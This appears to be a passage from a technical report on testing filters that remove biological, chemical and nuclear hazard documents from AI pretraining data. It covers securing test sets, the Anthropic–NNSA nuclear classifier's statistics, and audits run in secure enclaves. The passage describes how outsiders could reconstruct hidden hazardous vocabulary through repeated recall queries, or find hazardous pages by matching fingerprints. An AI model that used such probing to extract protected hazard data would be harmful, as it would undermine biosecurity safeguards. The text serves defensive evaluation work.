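The developer can store the documents' web addresses instead of their text and fetch the pages when needed, but pages disappear. Suppose a filter catches 450 of 500 hazardous documents, a recall of 90%. If 60 of the documents vanish, including 20 that the filter missed, measured recall rises to 410/440, or 93%, although the filter is the same. Pages can also change after experts have labeled them. A fingerprint, a short code computed from the text, reveals such changes, but anyone with a copy of the web can compute fingerprints for every page and find the hazardous documents by looking for matches. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this, as long as the key stays secret. It is better to store the numbers that identify the documents within the developer's own corpus, because these numbers are useless to outsiders and always lead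 to the same text.

If three organizations each hold a random third of the test set, a thief who breaks into one gets about 167 hazardous documents. The three can score the same filter and add up their counts, so the overall recall figure loses no precision. Its margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for a figure from one third alone. The bigger drawback is that the holders can't easily compare borderline documents, so their labeling standards may drift apart. Alternatively, one organization can store the whole set in encrypted form and divide the key so that any two of three people can unlock it. This avoids the drift but doesn't protect against theft while the set is unlocked.

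Access tiers protect the more hazardous documents by letting fewer people see them, but this also means that the fewest experts check the labels that matter most. There are also few such documents, so recall on them is hard to measure precisely. If the filter removes 5 of the 20 worst, its recall on them is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 49%. One wrong label changes the figure noticeably, and there may be nobody else with permission to view the document and catch the mistake.

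Documents are much harder to steal from a computer with no internet connection, but annotators who label by uplift need to check what information is already easy to find. They could search on a second computer, though their search terms would reveal what they were reading. An offline library of handbooks avoids this but goes out of date.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) recommends tamper-proof logs of who opened what, automatic alerts for unusual behavior and limits on how much one person can download. An expert who spends six minutes per document reads about 80 in a day, so a limit of 100 a day would not slow annotators working at that pace, but a thief with a stolen password would need 100 days to copy 10,000. The paper also suggests decoys, which are fake records that no legitimate user should need and that set off an alarm when opened.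 Decoys suit an archive better than a set in use, because annotators open every document. The developer also has to leave decoys out of the recall calculation.

Deleting a test set after two years limits how long it can leak but makes relabeling impossible. If the developer in the example of the revised codebook had deleted the text in 2026, it could not have corrected the old recall figure of 92%. The developer can at least delete the written reasons on a schedule and keep the short answers used to calculate the labels.

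The holder of a test set can keep the documents private and publish only totals, such as a filter's recall. A recall figure contains no hazardous text, but many such figures together can leak information. If outsiders can submit any filter and learn its recall, they can submit one that flags only documents containing the word "refrigerator". Its recall is the share of hazardous documents that contain the word. With enough such filters, outsiders could work out much of the hazardous documents' vocabulary. The holder can prevent this by allowing few submissions and rounding the results. Even so, honest developers who see only totals might learn that their filter missed 50 documents but not which ones, so they can't diagnose the problem. Outside experts also can't check whether the labels were right.

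### Gated papers and public questions

Anyone who wants the biology papers behind WMDP must apply through a form run by SecureBio, the nonprofit that also made BioTIER. Applicants give their name, email address and affiliations (or "N/A" if they have none), list every collaborator who might see the papers, and agree not to pass them to anyone else without permission. SecureBio tells applicants to write in if the papers haven't arrived within 24 hours, which leaves little time for checking anyone's background.

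Such a gate mainly deters casual users and leaves a record of who has the papers. That is reasonable for proxy papers but much too weak for documents that experts have labeled hazardous. The gate also reduces use. The Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* page on the data-sharing site Hugging Face appears to list about 25,700 recent downloads of the public exam questions and 565 of the gated papers, though many more people have a use for an exam.

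Li and colleagues removed sensitive questions from their test so that they could publish the rest (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). They immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped the team check that publication complied with US export controls, which restrict sending some technical information abroad. The team published the questions because private tests of hazardous knowledge limit outside research.

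This procedure removes the questions closest to the danger that people want to measure. Beam's developer tested the model on the chemistry questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes them as covering "prerequisite, adjacent, or component knowledge" and warns that the scores don't show whether a model would give hazardous help in a conversation.

Proxy documents have the same limitation when they are used to test a filter. In the example with three severity levels, the filter does worst on the most hazardous documents. A developer who drops those 20 documents to make the test set safe to publish will measure a recall of 445/480, or 93%, instead of 90%. Dropping the middle group too raises the measured recall to 95%. Publishing the proxy set is still worthwhile because outsiders can check its labels, but the developer should also test the filter on a private set and publish the difference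 in recall.

### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, announced a classifier that detects conversations about building nuclear weapons. Neither could give the other real examples to test it with, because the NNSA couldn't share classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

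NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude, Anthropic's model, in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons work from harmless talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept it at a classification level that allowed them to share it. Anthropic built the classifier from this list. To test it, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate new ones, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 synthetic prompts.

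The classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries, raised no false alarms and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures reveal the makeup of the test. If h is the share of harmful prompts, then

0.948h + (1 − h) = 0.962

so h = 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73%. Out of 300 prompts, roughly 219 would be harmful, of which the classifier missed 11, and 81 would be benign. By the rule of three, a clean result on 81 benign prompts is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.7%. Suppose the true rate on ordinary conversations were 1%, and one conversation in 10,000 were harmful. Fewer than one flag in 100 would then be correct.

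Anthropic took the absence of false alarms as a sign that the classifier wouldn't flag legitimate discussions. In deployment, though, it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, which had put nuclear weapons in the news. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, recognized them as harmless. Anthropic also reports that the deployed classifier caught test prompts from employees who didn't know it was running. But these employees were writing deliberately concerning prompts, so the result is little evidence that the classifier would catch people who disguise what they want.

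The detection rate has a similar weakness. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that the classifier labeled 5.2% of harmful conversations benign, but those conversations were prompts that Anthropic generated. The classifier and the test prompts both came from material that the NNSA was able to share. If a warning sign is classified, it may be missing from both, in which case the test wouldn't reveal the gap. NNSA staff know what they left out and could have noticed such a gap, but they may not have been free to say so. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it measured the final figures on prompts that hadn't already been used to refine the classifier.

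The classifier judged conversations, so the 94.8% isn't a recall figure for pretraining data. Questions in a conversation often reveal what the person wants, a clue that web pages lack. A synthetic prompt is also unlikely to resemble a badly scanned manual or a long history of the Cold War with one technical appendix. Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had already encountered this problem with their synthetic documents.

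The procedure could be adapted to documents. The agency would supply warning signs, the developer would generate documents from them, and the agency would check the labels. A better test would use the agency's real documents, if the developer's filter could be run on them.

### Auditing a filter without taking the documents

An outside auditor can check a filter's recall in several ways without the documents ever passing from one side to the other in readable form. Each arrangement requires the two sides to trust different things:

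| Arrangement | What the auditor must trust | What the developer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sends the filter to the auditor, who runs it on a hidden test set | That this is the filter the developer really used | That the auditor won't leak the filter |
| Both send encrypted material to a sealed computer, which reports only the recall | The hardware maker and the computer's published software | The same, and the auditor's test code and labels, which the developer can't see |
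| The auditor's experts read the developer's kept documents on its premises | That the sample comes from the real corpus | That the experts will keep what they read confidential |

Bloomfield and colleagues describe "trusted research environments", such as England's OpenSAFELY, in which approved researchers run code on health records that they can't export. Staff check the results before releasing them. If a weapons filter were tested this way, the results would be a few counts, which are easy to inspect. The auditor should still run the filter on a machine without a network connection, so that its code can't send documents out.

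A developer who doesn't want to hand over a filter can have it tested on a sealed computer. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for testing language models that would also work for filters. It uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The auditor first agrees on the test code and documents with a regulator, without showing them to the developer. The enclave runs published software that anyone can inspect and creates an encryption key, and the hardware signs a statement identifying the software that is running. After checking the signature, the developer encrypts the filter with the key, and the auditor encrypts the test code, documents and labels. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test code in isolation and releases a single combined result. It also publishes a signed record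 that ties the result to fingerprints of the filter, code and documents, so neither side can later swap one of them.

Everyone still has to trust the company that made the hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack such enclaves. Running the test on several makers' hardware makes a false result less likely, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that it makes a leak more likely, because breaking any one enclave exposes the documents.

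Their prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter model in the enclave at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. At the enclave's speed, processing 10,000 documents of 2,000 tokens each would take about four months. Filter classifiers are usually far smaller, and newer graphics processors have their own enclaves, so speed shouldn't be the main obstacle.

Agreeing on the test may take longer than running it. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a small trial by the nonprofit OpenMined with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The trial used an old public model and five rows of a biology dataset as harmless stand-ins. Each side supplied a fake version of its material so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real material, and both sides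 then reviewed and signed the code. The whole process took 28 minutes, of which the transfer and computation took just over one minute. For a filter audit, the fake version could be a set of recipes in the same file format as the hazardous documents.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a later trial with real secrets, in which two outside evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers. A filter's decisions on hidden documents are simpler to collect than a model's answers.

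Even if the test is perfectly secure, the signed record proves only that a certain filter achieved a certain recall, not that the developer used that filter on its pretraining data. The auditor can check this by running the filter on a random sample of the data that the developer kept. If the filter flags any documents in the sample, the developer used a different filter or threshold, or did not filter the data at all.

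The hidden test set also contains the auditor's documents, which may not resemble the developer's, so the auditor's experts have to read a sample of the real corpus to look for misses there. The auditor can require the developer to publish a fingerprint of the full list of documents before the auditor chooses the random numbers that select the sample. This prevents the developer from altering the corpus to suit the sample. The experts would read on the developer's premises and take away only their counts. Publishing the fingerprint first protects the sample from tampering but doesn't make it more informative. Even if the experts read 10,000 documents and find no misses, the guaranteed recall in the invented corpus is still only 23%.

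### Proposals for tiers and shared test sets

Recent proposals for controlling biological data would set the strictness of the safeguards by the type of data. At a meeting held 50 years after the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data that could help AI systems cause biological harm. Bloomfield and colleagues turned the idea into five Biosecurity Data Levels:

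| Level | Data, in brief | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost all biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or other complex life | Registered users, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users whose identity has been verified |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular project, inside a trusted research environment |
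| 4 | Data on variants with more dangerous traits than the natural viruses | Users who have also passed screening in advance |

The proposal wouldn't cover most test sets because it applies only to newly created data, and mainly to measurements of viruses. An old manual from the web would fall outside it. The experts' labels and reasons are new, however, and a developer could sort its own collection by similar levels of access. It could publish recall totals, share proxy documents on application, and keep the worst documents and the reasons for their labels in restricted storage, where filters would be run on them.

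Bloomfield and colleagues want the levels to depend on clear facts, such as the virus family and the amount of data. They criticize US rules that rely on scientists' judgment of what is "reasonably anticipated". The same wording makes the official definition of dual-use research hard to apply consistently. They propose that an independent Pathogen Data Board write the rules, with deadlines for its decisions and a right of appeal. The rules would bind private companies as well as researchers with government grants. They also want public money to fund a shared trusted research environment, because small laboratories couldn't afford their own. Some of the same researchers made the case in *Science* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*).

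These are still proposals. According to the paper, the link between kinds of data and dangerous abilities needs more testing, and hiding data from the people who work with it may prove "very difficult or impossible".

No organization appears to offer developers a shared set of expert-labeled hazardous documents for testing filters. SecureBio comes closest with BioTIER, which it offers to developers for testing models before release. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* states that model documentation or risk frameworks from all the leading AI companies cite SecureBio's tests. But BioTIER consists of prompts and measures whether models refuse them.

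SecureBio, a government institute or a body like the proposed board could also hold a document set. If five developers each paid $300,000 for expert readings, they would spend $1.5 million on five sets with five definitions of "hazardous". With one shared set, they would pay for the readings once and could compare their filters directly. There would also be fewer copies to guard, though a single theft would compromise everyone's test.

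The holder would need better security than most research groups have. In October 2026, UK AISI announced changes to the security of its own dangerous-capability tests and acknowledged that work remained. The set would also become less useful over time, because a developer learns a little about the hidden documents each time the holder scores their filter. The holder would have to replace some of the documents regularly and pay experts to label the new ones.
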